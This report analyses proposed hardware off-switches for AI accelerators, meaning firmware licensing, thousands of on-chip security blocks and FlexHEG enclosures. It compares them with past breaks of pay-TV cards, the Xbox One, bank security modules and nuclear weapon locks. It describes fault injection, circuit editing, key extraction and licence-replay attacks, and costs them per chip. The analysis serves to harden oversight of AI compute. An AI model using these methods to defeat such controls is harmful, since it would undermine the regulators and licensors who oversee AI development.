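| Special samples | Public or not needed, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | Does not apply |

Special samples are copies with some defences turned off or with secrets the attacker already knows. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000 to buy, specialised equipment up to €200,000, and bespoke equipment more.

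The laboratory adds the two sets of points. The product's rating depends on its easiest attack:

| Score of the easiest attack | The product resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential |
| 31 or more | High attack potential |

Two of the published attacks on the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, show how the scoring works. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from a certification body.

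| Factor | Reading the antifuses with an ion beam | Skipping an instruction with a voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 + 4 | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | 5 + 4 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 5 + 6 | 1 + 2 |
| Special samples | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 + 14 = 29 | 11 + 7 = 18 |

The scores assume that each attack took more than a month to develop, and that an attacker with instructions could repeat the ion-beam attack within a week and the glitch within a day. If the ion-beam attack were the only one, these scores would give the chip a "moderate" rating, but the glitch lowers it to "basic".

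The same ion-beam attack would score much lower if the antifuses held a key shared by every chip. ENISA says an attack that reveals a shared master key generally gets no points for exploitation, because the instructions passed to the next attacker would include the key. The total would fall from 29 to 15, too low for any rating.

The scale suits cheap smartcards better than accelerators. An attack that uses up nine samples gets no points for access, but nine accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $270,000. An attack that ruined 400 accelerators for every success would get only 6 exploitation points for access, despite losses of $12 million. But equipment that costs more than €200,000 gets many points, even though the owner of a large data centre could easily afford it. The scale rates equipment mainly by purchase price, although laboratories may lower the rating if attackers can rent the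 instrument. Lowering the ion beam to "specialised" would reduce the illustrative score from 29 to 25.

### What a certificate leaves out

A Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version of a product and the claims its manufacturer chose to make. ENISA says that testing a new chip at the most demanding level should take about three person-months. Evaluators can estimate how long a slower attack would take, but they are unlikely to spend more than that attacking a product themselves. An owner who wants to disable the off-switches on thousands of accelerators could spend years on an attack.

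When a product is built on a certified chip, its evaluators reuse the chip's earlier results instead of evaluating the chip again. This saves time, but a mistake in the first evaluation can carry over to many products. The Infineon flaw behind EUCLEAK went unnoticed in about 80 evaluations.

The score can also depend on whether design documents stay secret. Suppose an attack scores 33, including 6 identification points because it requires design documents that the manufacturer guards closely. If someone steals and publishes them, the score falls to 27 and the chip no longer resists attackers with high potential. A government that wanted to defeat an off-switch might well have those documents already.

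"High" also has no upper limit, so a chip that scores 31 gets the same rating as one that would take a national laboratory ten years to break. That difference might be the most important thing to know about a chip used for an off-switch.

Whether an attack is useful depends on what it obtains. ENISA compares two cards. The first holds individual keys that stop working within days of the card being reported lost, so taking a week to extract them is pointless. The second holds keys for a whole system, so taking a year to extract them may be worthwhile. An attack that removes an accelerator's licence check stays useful for as long as the accelerator is worth running.

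An accelerator in a tamper-responding enclosure would also need a different evaluation. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a separate method for such devices, and that method adds a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. An owner working in their own building would have as much time as they wanted.

### The public record

Ratings predict how well a device will resist attack, so it helps to compare them with what happened to devices that motivated attackers possessed for years.

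Criminals and intelligence agencies rarely announce successful attacks, so the public record makes devices look more secure than they are. It also makes attacks look easier than they are, because people who give up rarely publish their failures. Nobody knows how many people tried to break most of these devices, so the cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

| Device | Time to first public break | Was it a class break? | What the defender could still do |
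|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV's pay-television cards | Within about two years | Yes | Change keys, disable hacked cards by broadcast, replace the cards |
| Xbox One | 12 years | Potentially, for the original model | Sell newer hardware and refuse online services |
| IBM 4758 | About four years, through its commands; none through its casing | Yes, for modules running the same banking software | Update the software and restrict access |
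| Permissive action links on nuclear weapons | None known | Unknown | Guard the weapon, recover it or destroy it |

### Pay-television cards

Satellite broadcasters gave each subscriber a smartcard that calculated the keys for the channels they had paid for. The cards often shared a secret key, so breaking one allowed pirates to make many counterfeits. Demand for these was strong because broadcasters usually had the rights to films in only one or two countries. *Tamper Resistance* recounts that when a British service encrypted *Star Trek* in 1993, viewers in Germany could not buy it legally. Selling forged cards remained legal in Canada until 2002.

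Some early attacks worked without tampering with the chip. Some pay-TV broadcasters gave every new card access to all channels, then sent messages cancelling the ones the customer had not bought. Pirates put a device between the card and the decoder to block those messages. A licence that expires unless it is renewed avoids this weakness.

Pirates then began reading keys from the wires inside the chips. In response, broadcasters hid spare keys and algorithms in each card and activated them by broadcast when counterfeits appeared. The counterfeits stopped working until pirates repeated the attack. Oliver Kömmerling, a chip security specialist, got around this defence by damaging a chip so that it stepped through its entire memory, including the spare keys.

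The industry then added dedicated cryptographic circuits. In the first version, one chip calculated the key for the current programme and a second chip controlled its release. Pirates tapped the wire between the two chips. An accelerator with its licence check on a separate chip could have a similar weakness.

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, launched in 1994. Pirates broke its first card within about two years, and then broke the replacement. In late 2000, DirecTV began sending the cards many small updates that did nothing obvious, which pirates had to accept to keep receiving television. The updates eventually formed a complete program, and on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV used it to disable hacked cards. The program wrote to a part of the cards' memory that could be written only once, so they no longer started properly.

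The signal disabled a large share of that generation's hacked cards, but piracy continued. Some pirates had already broken DirecTV's next card, and others sold devices that worked around the damage. DirecTV introduced another generation in 2002 and later stopped supporting the older ones. There appears to be no publicly known break of the 2002 generation.

DirecTV could reach the pirates because they needed its broadcasts, and it could afford to replace the cards because they were cheap. A licensor would have neither advantage over someone who had removed an accelerator's licence check. The chip could run indefinitely without any message from the licensor, and the owner would have no reason to exchange it for a better-protected one. The owner might still want new software from the manufacturer, but could inspect it or refuse to install it.

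### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013 with unusually strong protection against unauthorised software. TechSpot reports that hackers had defeated its predecessor, the Xbox 360, by glitching its reset line, and that Microsoft designed the new console to prevent this. Nobody publicly broke the hardware until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss.

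A separate security processor checks the Xbox One's software before the rest of the console starts. Its permanent start-up program contains only about 19 kilobytes of heavily reviewed code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The processor isolates parts of its memory from each other, checks two signatures and adds random delays.

Gaasedelen used two voltage glitches during the same start-up. The first stopped the processor from turning on its memory protection, and the second made it jump to data that Gaasedelen controlled. Each worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one attempt in 10,000. At one attempt per second, a success would take just under three hours on average. Finding reliable settings took millions of attempts, and Gaasedelen had to use side channels to follow what the processor was doing.

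*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the attack gives complete control of the console and that Microsoft cannot fix it with an update because the flaw is in the silicon. The attack affects only early Xbox One hardware. An attacker has to modify each console, but TechSpot mentions speculation that someone could build an add-on chip to automate the glitches, which would make the attack a class break for the original model.

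Microsoft had moved on to newer consoles long before 2026, so the break did it little harm. An off-switch that lasted 12 years would probably outlast the commercial value of the accelerator it controlled. But similar protection may work less well on an accelerator than it did on the Xbox One. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run their own software in a restricted developer mode, which removed one reason to attack the console. A company with thousands of locked accelerators would also have far more to gain than a console hacker, and could afford a larger team.

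### The IBM 4758

Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the IBM 4758, the bank security module with a tamper-sensing mesh. *Tamper Resistance* reports that they never found a way to attack its hardware. Published accounts of failed attacks are rare, and this one supports the module's level 4 rating, the first for any commercial product.

Most banks ran an IBM program on the 4758 that let an ordinary computer ask the module to check PINs, encrypt data or exchange keys with other modules. Mike Bond and Anderson found sequences of permitted commands that made the module reveal PINs or keys. The mesh did not stop these attacks because they involved no physical contact with the module.

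One method exploited the short keys of DES, an older cipher. A DES key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion. But suppose the module encrypts the same known message under 16,384 (2¹⁴) different keys. An attacker who needs to find only one of them can expect to try about

2⁵⁶ / 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² ≈ 4.4 trillion

values. In 2002 Richard Clayton and Bond carried out this kind of search with a circuit board costing about $1,000, then used the key they found to extract others from the module.

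The flaws affected every 4758 running the same version of the program, but an attacker needed access to the bank's computer and, for some attacks, an employee's privileges. IBM could fix the program without replacing the modules. *Tamper Resistance* attributes many of the flaws to the need to work with older equipment and says that most other security modules were worse. Visa occasionally required new commands, which could introduce weaknesses into every bank's modules.

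Software flaws have also defeated other well-protected modules. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found one that let them install their own firmware on a Gemalto module and download all its secrets. Many banks now put extra access controls around their security modules, and some companies sell firewalls for this purpose.

An intruder who took over the computer connected to a licensor's security module might not need to steal the signing key, because they could use the module to sign as many licences as they wanted.

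### Permissive action links

Permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, are the closest precedent for an off-switch because they are meant to stop someone who has captured a weapon from using it. Bank modules and pay-television cards, by contrast, mainly protect secrets.

The locks were a response to worries about American weapons in Europe. In 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases were alarmed to find nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. Later versions used longer codes and limited the number of wrong guesses, and some let custodians disable the weapon. According to public accounts, designers put the lock deep inside the weapon so that bypassing it would require extensive disassembly and rebuilding. Petrie's proposal to put security circuits right beside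 the logic they control follows similar reasoning.

Nobody has publicly reported bypassing one of these locks. But no hostile group is known to have captured a weapon fitted with one, and researchers cannot buy samples to test. The lack of known breaks is therefore much weaker evidence of security than the Xbox One's record over 12 years in millions of homes.

A weapon is also easier to lock than an accelerator. It is almost never in use, so the lock can stay closed, whereas an accelerator has to work all day and stop only when its permission expires. Soldiers guard the weapon, and the lock may only have to delay a captor until they can recover or destroy it. An off-switch might have to resist the accelerator's owner for years without anyone coming to retrieve the chip.

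The people in charge of a lock can also make it useless. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for America's Minuteman missiles, said that the Air Force set the codes for a separate lock on those missiles to eight zeros until 1977 because commanders worried that the lock might delay a launch. The Air Force denied this in 2014. A licensor afraid of interrupting honest customers could similarly weaken an off-switch by issuing licences that last for years.

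## Where are proposed off-switches open to physical attack?

Researchers have published three off-switch designs in enough detail to compare them with the known attacks. One adds a licence check to the firmware of existing accelerators. Another builds thousands of small checking circuits into a new chip, and a third seals an accelerator in an enclosure with a separate processor that controls it. All three require the owner to keep obtaining licences, but each puts the check in a different place, so an attacker would need different tools for each.

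### Licensing in existing firmware

The quickest design to deploy needs no new hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a firmware update that would make an accelerator check its own licences. Each licence is a small file that names one chip and contains a serial number and an allowance in clock cycles. The example in the paper grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 gigahertz. The chip would work like this:

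1. At start-up, secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence. It accepts one only if the licence names this chip, has a higher serial number than any the chip has used, grants a sensible allowance, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. The firmware records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the firmware halts the chip and looks for another licence.

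The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the design depends on the chip running the right firmware. An owner might try to install an older release, which has a valid manufacturer's signature but no licence check. To prevent this, the chip keeps a version counter that can only go up, and refuses any release with a version number lower than the counter.

A release with a mistake that lets owners skip the licence check is harder to deal with, because they can keep that version for good by declining later updates. NVIDIA made a similar mistake in 2021. After restricting cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the restriction from one model.

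The chip also has to keep a record of which licences it has used. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier copy and reuse a licence. Signing the record would not help, because the earlier copy would also have a valid signature. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 100 fuses and one per licence, a chip could use 100 licences in its lifetime. The design discards any unused allowance at power-off, so an owner who restarted the chip every week would run out in less than two years. Alternatively, the chip could request a licence for a fresh nonce at each start-up, and would then need no record.

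This design still depends on a secret, the chip's attestation key. The regulator needs proof that owners of existing chips have installed the new firmware and raised the version counter, and the chip would provide that proof by attestation. An owner who extracted the key could report an update that never happened.

NVIDIA's documentation says the H100 has secure boot and protection against old firmware, so Petrie concluded that it probably has the necessary hardware. Petrie accepts that the design is open to physical attack, but suggests that attackers might need expensive equipment and would struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. The point about scale is more convincing than the one about expense, because equipment for voltage glitches costs as little as $50. A glitch during secure boot could let the chip run firmware with no licence check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025)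 describes firmware controls of this kind as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, without replacing export controls.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's design of September 2025 moves the check into new circuits. It spreads thousands of security blocks over the accelerator, and each one controls a small but necessary piece of the chip's logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Each block works independently:

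1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero, so its piece of logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner passes to the licensor.
3. The licensor signs a licence for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, then increases its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its piece of logic again.

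The circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip need little protection, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted. An attacker who interfered with those circuits could stop the chip from receiving licences but could not create a valid one.

The size estimate largely holds up. A compact circuit for the signature scheme ECDSA has about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The paper presents this share of transistors as a share of the die's area. Memory packs transistors more tightly than ordinary logic does, so the blocks could take up somewhat more than 0.5% of the area.

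The licensor's workload also looks manageable. In one of the paper's examples, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and each block gets two licences a day. That requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. One of the fastest commercial security modules makes 20,000 a second, so the licensor would need at least two of them, plus spares.

Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once the designer adds glitch detectors, random masking, and cryptographic circuits whose timing does not depend on the data. This is only partly right for the main design, because masking and constant timing protect secrets, and a block that only verifies signatures has none. But the block still needs protection against faults, which could easily take up more space than the signature circuit. For example, adding one of He and colleagues' timing monitors to each of 10,000 blocks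 would take up almost 2% of an H100, though less on a newer process.

The designer could instead use fewer, larger blocks. A thousand blocks of 400,000 transistors each would still add up to 0.5% of the H100's transistors, and each block would have ten times as many transistors as before, but an attacker would have fewer blocks to defeat.

### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

FlexHEG puts the check in a separate chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a "guarantee processor" that sits between the accelerator and the outside world, with both inside a tamper-responding enclosure. It could verify many kinds of claim about how the owner uses the accelerator. As an off-switch, it would work roughly as follows:

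1. The manufacturer seals the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor in the enclosure.
2. Data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can block them.
3. The owner regularly supplies a new licence, which also states the oldest firmware version that the guarantee processor may run.
4. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if the licence has run out or the firmware is too old.
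5. If sensors detect an intrusion, they erase the keys and, optionally, blow fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

Unlike the basic firmware design, the licence can make owners install fixes, because it sets a minimum firmware version. Once engineers correct a flaw, the licensor can require the new version in the next licence, and an owner who refuses the update loses the use of the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues suggest an update every three months. An owner could therefore exploit a flaw for up to three months after it is corrected, or longer if the flaw also lets the owner bypass the licence.

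The guarantee processor needs a way to detect when a licence has expired. Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of clock cycles. With a counter, the owner could save up allowance by leaving the accelerator idle, so the licensor might have to ask for reports of how much each accelerator has run.

FlexHEG has more secrets to protect than the other designs. The guarantee processor signs its claims with a private key and uses other keys to encrypt traffic between accelerators. In the proposed network, each guarantee processor shares its encryption key with every partner it sends data to. An attacker who extracted the keys from one device could read or imitate transmissions from all the devices that send data to it.

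The off-switch itself depends more on the connection between the guarantee processor and the accelerator. According to Petrie and Aarne, a guarantee processor fitted to an existing accelerator would be easier to separate from it, and smugglers could divert accelerators before anyone fitted one. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator's die would avoid both problems, but it would take several years and require the chip designer's help.

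If someone gets through the enclosure, the guarantee processor is open to the same glitches as any other secure chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result, so that a glitch would have to affect two of them in the same way. They add that a compromised processor might be used for sabotage, so each extra supplier adds risk.

Ansari compares flexHEG with the security blocks. The blocks are spread over the chip, which avoids a single point of failure but leaves them without a protective boundary. FlexHEG has a boundary that engineers can strengthen, but it depends on one processor. Passing all of the accelerator's traffic through that processor may also slow the accelerator down, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

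| Design | What must stay secret on the device | What must stay unaltered | Main classes of physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Attestation key | Firmware, version counter, record of used licences, meter | Fault injection; tampering with stored records |
| Security blocks | Nothing in the main version | Public key, nonce generator, allowance, the logic each block controls | Circuit editing; faults that reach many blocks |
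| FlexHEG | Signing key and encryption keys | Enclosure, guarantee processor, its connection to the accelerator | Breaching the enclosure; fault injection once inside |

No one appears to have published a physical attack test of any of these off-switches on a data-centre AI accelerator. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. *WADJET* (2026) presents an architecture and experimental findings for authorising jobs, but on FPGA accelerators. The flexHEG prototype measures an accelerator's power use but cannot switch the accelerator off.

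Commercial licensing shows that the basic function is practical. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some features of their processors. But a customer who defeats that system gains only some extra features, so its commercial use is weak evidence of how well an off-switch would resist a determined owner. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists a tamper-resistant GPU module as a suggested research project, and cites estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop protection against state attackers.

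### No secret to steal, but plenty to alter

Reading the public key in a security block does not help the owner forge a licence, but the switch still fails if the owner can change something. Any of these changes could be enough:

- **The public key:** if the owner replaces it with their own, they can sign their own licences, and the block will correctly accept them.
- **The nonce generator:** if it repeats itself, old licences become valid again. Suppose a disturbance left only a million possible nonces. An owner who had kept 1,000 old licences would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each new nonce.
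- **The signature check:** if it always passes, the owner does not need the licensor at all.
- **The allowance:** if it stops counting down, one licence lasts until the power goes off.
- **The controlled logic:** if it works regardless of the allowance, the rest of the block no longer matters.

Engineers call this kind of protection integrity, as opposed to secrecy. Encryption and masking don't provide it. To protect integrity, Petrie recommends building the public key into the wiring, mixing random bits from several sources, keeping duplicate counters that have to agree, and putting the security transistors next to the logic they control.

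If accelerators share no secret, an attacker has to tamper with each one separately. That may leave marks that an inspector can find, whereas a copied key leaves none on the chips that use it. But an attack on integrity can still be a class break, because attackers can share techniques as well as keys. For example, they could share a glitch that makes a block accept a false licence.

### How much do thousands of blocks help?

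Petrie argues that redundancy reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders. A defender normally has to stop every attack, but here the attacker has to defeat every block. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of defeating all *n* blocks is

*p*ⁿ

With 1,000 blocks and a 99% success rate, that is about 0.00004, the same 1 in 23,000 as for a thousand ion-beam edits.

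This calculation is valid only if the attacker needs to defeat all the blocks, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Its introduction says an attacker would have to get past "every single security block", but the description of the design says "the majority". The difference is enormous. At a 99% success rate, an attacker would leave an average of ten blocks locked out of 1,000:

| Blocks that can stay locked without making the chip useless | Attacker's chance of success |
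|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| Up to 5 | 7% |
| Up to 10 | 58% |
| Up to 499 (the attacker needs only a majority) | Almost 100% |

Which row applies depends on where the designer puts the blocks. If every calculation passes through all of them, one locked block spoils every calculation. But an accelerator has many identical cores, and manufacturers already sell chips with some faulty cores switched off. If each block controlled part of only one core, the attacker could avoid the locked cores and use the rest. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to check that several blocks control each route through the chip. Getting the full benefit of redundancy would require putting some of those blocks on routes that all the cores share.

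The same requirement creates a reliability problem for honest owners, because a broken block can stop the accelerator just as a locked one can. If each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, then with 1,000 blocks per accelerator, about 0.1% of accelerators would fail each year because of the off-switch, or 100 in a fleet of 100,000. With 10,000 blocks, it would be about 1%, or 1,000 accelerators. A manufacturer could let the accelerator keep working with a few broken blocks, but then it could also keep working with a few that an attacker had failed to unlock.

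The attacker may also be able to try again, because a failed glitch often just causes a reset, whereas a failed edit with an ion beam can ruin the chip. If the attacker can make a second attempt on each block that is still locked, without losing the blocks already defeated, the success rate per block rises from 99% to 99.99%, and the chance of defeating all 1,000 rises from 0.004% to 90%. The designer can prevent this by making early successes expire before the attacker can finish. Limiting how much allowance a block will accept at once would help, as would Petrie's suggestion that a block reset its allowance when it detects a glitch.

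### When one weakness affects every block

The blocks may not fail independently. They have the same public key and possibly the same layout, and they may share a power supply, a clock and a reset signal. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker finds one weakness that defeats them all. The overall chance of success is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ

The attacker's chance can't fall below *q*, however many blocks there are. If *q* is 1%, the chance is 1.004% with 1,000 blocks and still about 1% with 10,000, even though the second term has almost disappeared. Beyond a certain number, adding more copies of the same block achieves almost nothing, and the designer should work on reducing *q*.

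A shared weakness is also worse than the formula suggests, because it would probably exist in every accelerator of that model. With 10,000 accelerators, an attacker who found the weakness could unlock them all, while one who had to defeat the blocks separately, with a 0.004% chance per accelerator, would most likely unlock none.

Petrie therefore suggests mixing different types of block on the same chip. If three types each have a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three types are flawed is 0.1%. Every important route needs at least one block of each type; otherwise an attacker could use the routes that only the flawed type controls.

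The paper sketches several alternatives to the main design:

| Type of block | What it avoids | What it depends on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in place of random nonces | A flaw in the random number generator | About 2,000 antifuses per block for daily licences over five years, and a high-voltage supply to set them |
| Shared secret key in place of a public key | Attacks on public-key cryptography | Secret keys, both on the chip and in the licensor's database |
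| List of secret bits in place of cryptography | Attacks on any cryptographic algorithm | 10,000 secret antifuses per block |

A block of the last type requires 50 of its 10,000 secret bits for each licence. After 100 licences, up to 5,000 bits have been revealed, so on average the attacker knows 25 of the next 50 and has to guess the rest. There are 2²⁵ possibilities, about 34 million, and trying them all at one per second would take about a year. The attack would take less time if the block happened to request more bits that the attacker already knew. This security margin is much smaller than a modern signature scheme's, but it would remain even if a mathematical discovery broke every signature scheme.

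Blocks with shared keys or secret bits have a problem that the public key removed, which is that someone could read the secrets from their antifuses with an ion beam. Each block therefore needs a different secret, and the licensor must hold a copy of them all. For a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, a database of 256-bit keys would occupy 32 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Ansari's objection about masking also applies fully to these blocks, because their keys could leak through side channels.

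### Hardwired cryptography in a bad month

The main design builds ECDSA into the chip's circuitry, which no update could replace. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public one, and the computer's owner could then sign licences for every accelerator that used that key. Chips already in use would stay vulnerable until their owners retired them.

The obvious remedy is a newer algorithm that resists quantum computers. Several of these rely on problems that appear very hard to solve in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. But on 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a faster quantum method for certain lattice problems, found by one of its AI models. A panel of cryptographers assessed the method for the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. They found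 that it does not break the US lattice standards, and although they expect it to improve, they still advised organisations to keep moving to the new algorithms. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

In the same week, US officials urged a faster transition because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, 2026) reported that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Because the details are secret, most chip designers can't tell whether the discoveries affect ECDSA.

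An accelerator designed now might not go on sale for two or three years and could then be useful for another five. A designer who hardwires a single algorithm is therefore relying on it to stay secure until the mid-2030s. Recent events make that assumption look weaker for elliptic curves and somewhat less certain for lattices. Using both an elliptic-curve block and a lattice block on every important route would be safer, since an attacker would have to break both algorithms.

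A third option is a signature scheme built only from hash functions, which turn any message into a short fingerprint. It does not rely on elliptic curves or lattices. However, the smallest signature in NIST's main hash-based standard is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical ECDSA signature. Licensing 10,000 blocks separately would take about 79 megabytes per accelerator each time, instead of 640 kilobytes. Hash-based signatures would be practical for a handful of backup blocks, or for larger blocks that each control more of the chip.

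The firmware design and flexHEG can change their licensing algorithm through an update, but updates have a similar problem, because the chip checks their signatures with an algorithm that may itself be permanent. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures for updates. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption is broken, but gains nothing by recording licences and waiting. The old licences are harmless if the licensor can change the algorithm before anyone can forge a signature.

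### Is the switch itself a vulnerability?

NVIDIA argues that an off-switch would make accelerators less secure. In its August 2025 post, the company called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its argument should still be addressed. An attacker could steal the signing key or block renewals, and one who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable every accelerator that depended on it.

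Accelerators already depend on the manufacturer's firmware key, which a thief could use to sign malicious firmware. Petrie notes that in the firmware design this key is as sensitive as the regulator's, since its holder could remove the licence check, and that a dishonest employee might do the same. If the manufacturer loses its firmware key today, existing accelerators continue to work, but with an off-switch, losing the licensing key would eventually stop them.

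Splitting control of the signing key among several organisations reduces the risk of both theft and loss. A rule might require any three of five custodians to approve each licence, for example. Petrie suggests requiring two-thirds of the approved regulators. Suppose each custodian independently has a 5% chance of having its share stolen over some period, and a 5% chance of losing it:

| Approvals needed | Chance that thieves can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
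|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring every custodian's approval makes theft almost impossible, but any one of them can then halt the fleet through carelessness or in a political dispute. Requiring approval from, for example, three of five custodians protects against both theft and a halt caused by one custodian. As with the security blocks, the figures are valid only if the custodians fail independently. If all five kept their shares in security modules with the same flaw, such as the one behind EUCLEAK, a thief might use one technique against all of them.

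Another reply is to use a different key for each batch of accelerators. If a million accelerators are divided into 100 batches, a stolen key unlocks only 10,000. This works only if the licensor stores the keys in separate places. Using a different key for each batch also conflicts with Petrie's advice to build the public key into the wiring, because the factory would have to change its manufacturing pattern each time. Storing the public keys in antifuses would be easier, but then someone could tamper with the process that writes the keys.

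Longer licences protect honest owners if the licensor's service fails or an enemy blocks it, but they also give thieves more time to use stolen accelerators. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and owners renew after 15. Honest owners could keep working through any interruption shorter than 15 days, but a thief could use a stolen accelerator for between 15 and 30 days. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency licences delivered by satellite link or on storage devices carried to the data centre.

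That protection has a gap in the security-block design. The blocks lose their allowance when they lose power and generate new nonces when it returns, so the owner can't keep a spare licence. If a data centre loses power while the licensor is unreachable, its accelerators will not work again until the licensor is reachable, no matter how long their licences were meant to last. An attacker who could cause both failures at once could shut down a data centre without stealing any keys. The firmware design is less vulnerable because it can store unused licences. However, an owner who expected to lose authorisation could stockpile them, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an owner has used the old licences before issuing more.

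FlexHEG has a different danger, because its response to tampering may destroy the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper sensors and their response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. A hacker who took over the guarantee processor could still stop the accelerator, but should not be able to blow its fuses.

None of these measures addresses NVIDIA's complaint about a permanent flaw. If a mistake in the security blocks made them reject valid licences, the licensor could not help, however well it had protected its keys. Petrie replies that chip designers already control this risk in the many other ready-made circuits they put on a chip. They do, through extensive testing, but a fault in one of those circuits can often be handled by switching the circuit off or bypassing it. The manufacturer could not allow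 this for a security block without also giving attackers a way to disable or bypass it.

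## How much resistance is enough when an attacker needs thousands of chips?

A good enough laboratory might defeat any of these off-switches on one accelerator, but training a large AI model takes many accelerators. Petrie sets the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) notes that the number an attacker needs depends on the aim. Breaking rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips. Fine-tuning or running a forbidden model might take a few, and copying a powerful model out of a protected device might take only one. An off-switch is unlikely to stop someone who needs one chip, but it could stop someone who needs thousands if unlocking each one takes enough money or time.

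### What the ten-thousandth chip costs

The cost of unlocking *n* chips is roughly

total cost = *F* + *nc*/*y*

where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *c* is the cost of each attempt, including the chip, and *y* is the share of chips that survive. If only half survive, the attacker has to buy and work on two chips for every one that ends up unlocked.

Suppose two attacks on a $30,000 accelerator each cost $20 million to develop. One uses a $100 add-on board that glitches the licence check without harming the chip. The other edits each chip's wiring with an ion beam, which costs $5,000 per attempt and ruins half the chips.

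| Chips unlocked | Cost per chip with the add-on board | Cost per chip with circuit editing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About $20 million | About $20 million |
| 100 | $230,100 | $270,000 |
| 10,000 | $32,100 | $72,000 |

The choice of attack makes little difference to the total cost for 100 chips, but for 10,000 chips the total is $321 million with the add-on board and $720 million with the other attack. The add-on board is a class break, like the attacks on pay-television cards, because each additional chip costs little more than its purchase price.

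NVIDIA's own test driver had disabled the mining limiter on one model of its gaming cards, and the limiter was later defeated by a class break. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080 Ti*, hackers and the company went back and forth for a year before someone bypassed it completely. The limiter had much weaker protection than an off-switch would need, but its failure shows how little a restriction achieves once a bypass is available to everyone.

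Making the attack harder to develop does little to stop a large attacker. If the development cost *F* doubles to $40 million, attacking 10,000 chips costs only $2,000 more per chip. Forcing the attacker to do slow, risky work on every chip adds far more to the cost.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design so that an attacker who defeats one version can unlock only a fraction of all chips. With four versions in circulation, unlocking all of them would mean paying *F* four times, but an attacker who could choose which chips to buy would buy only the weakest version.

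### A billion dollars and 10,000 chips

The main adversary in Petrie's threat model is a secret, non-state project with hardware expertise and a budget of, for example, $1 billion. If the project bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, it would have $70,000 per chip left to spend on unlocking them. Commercial laboratories charge hundreds or thousands of dollars for a simple edit, so the project may not be limited by money.

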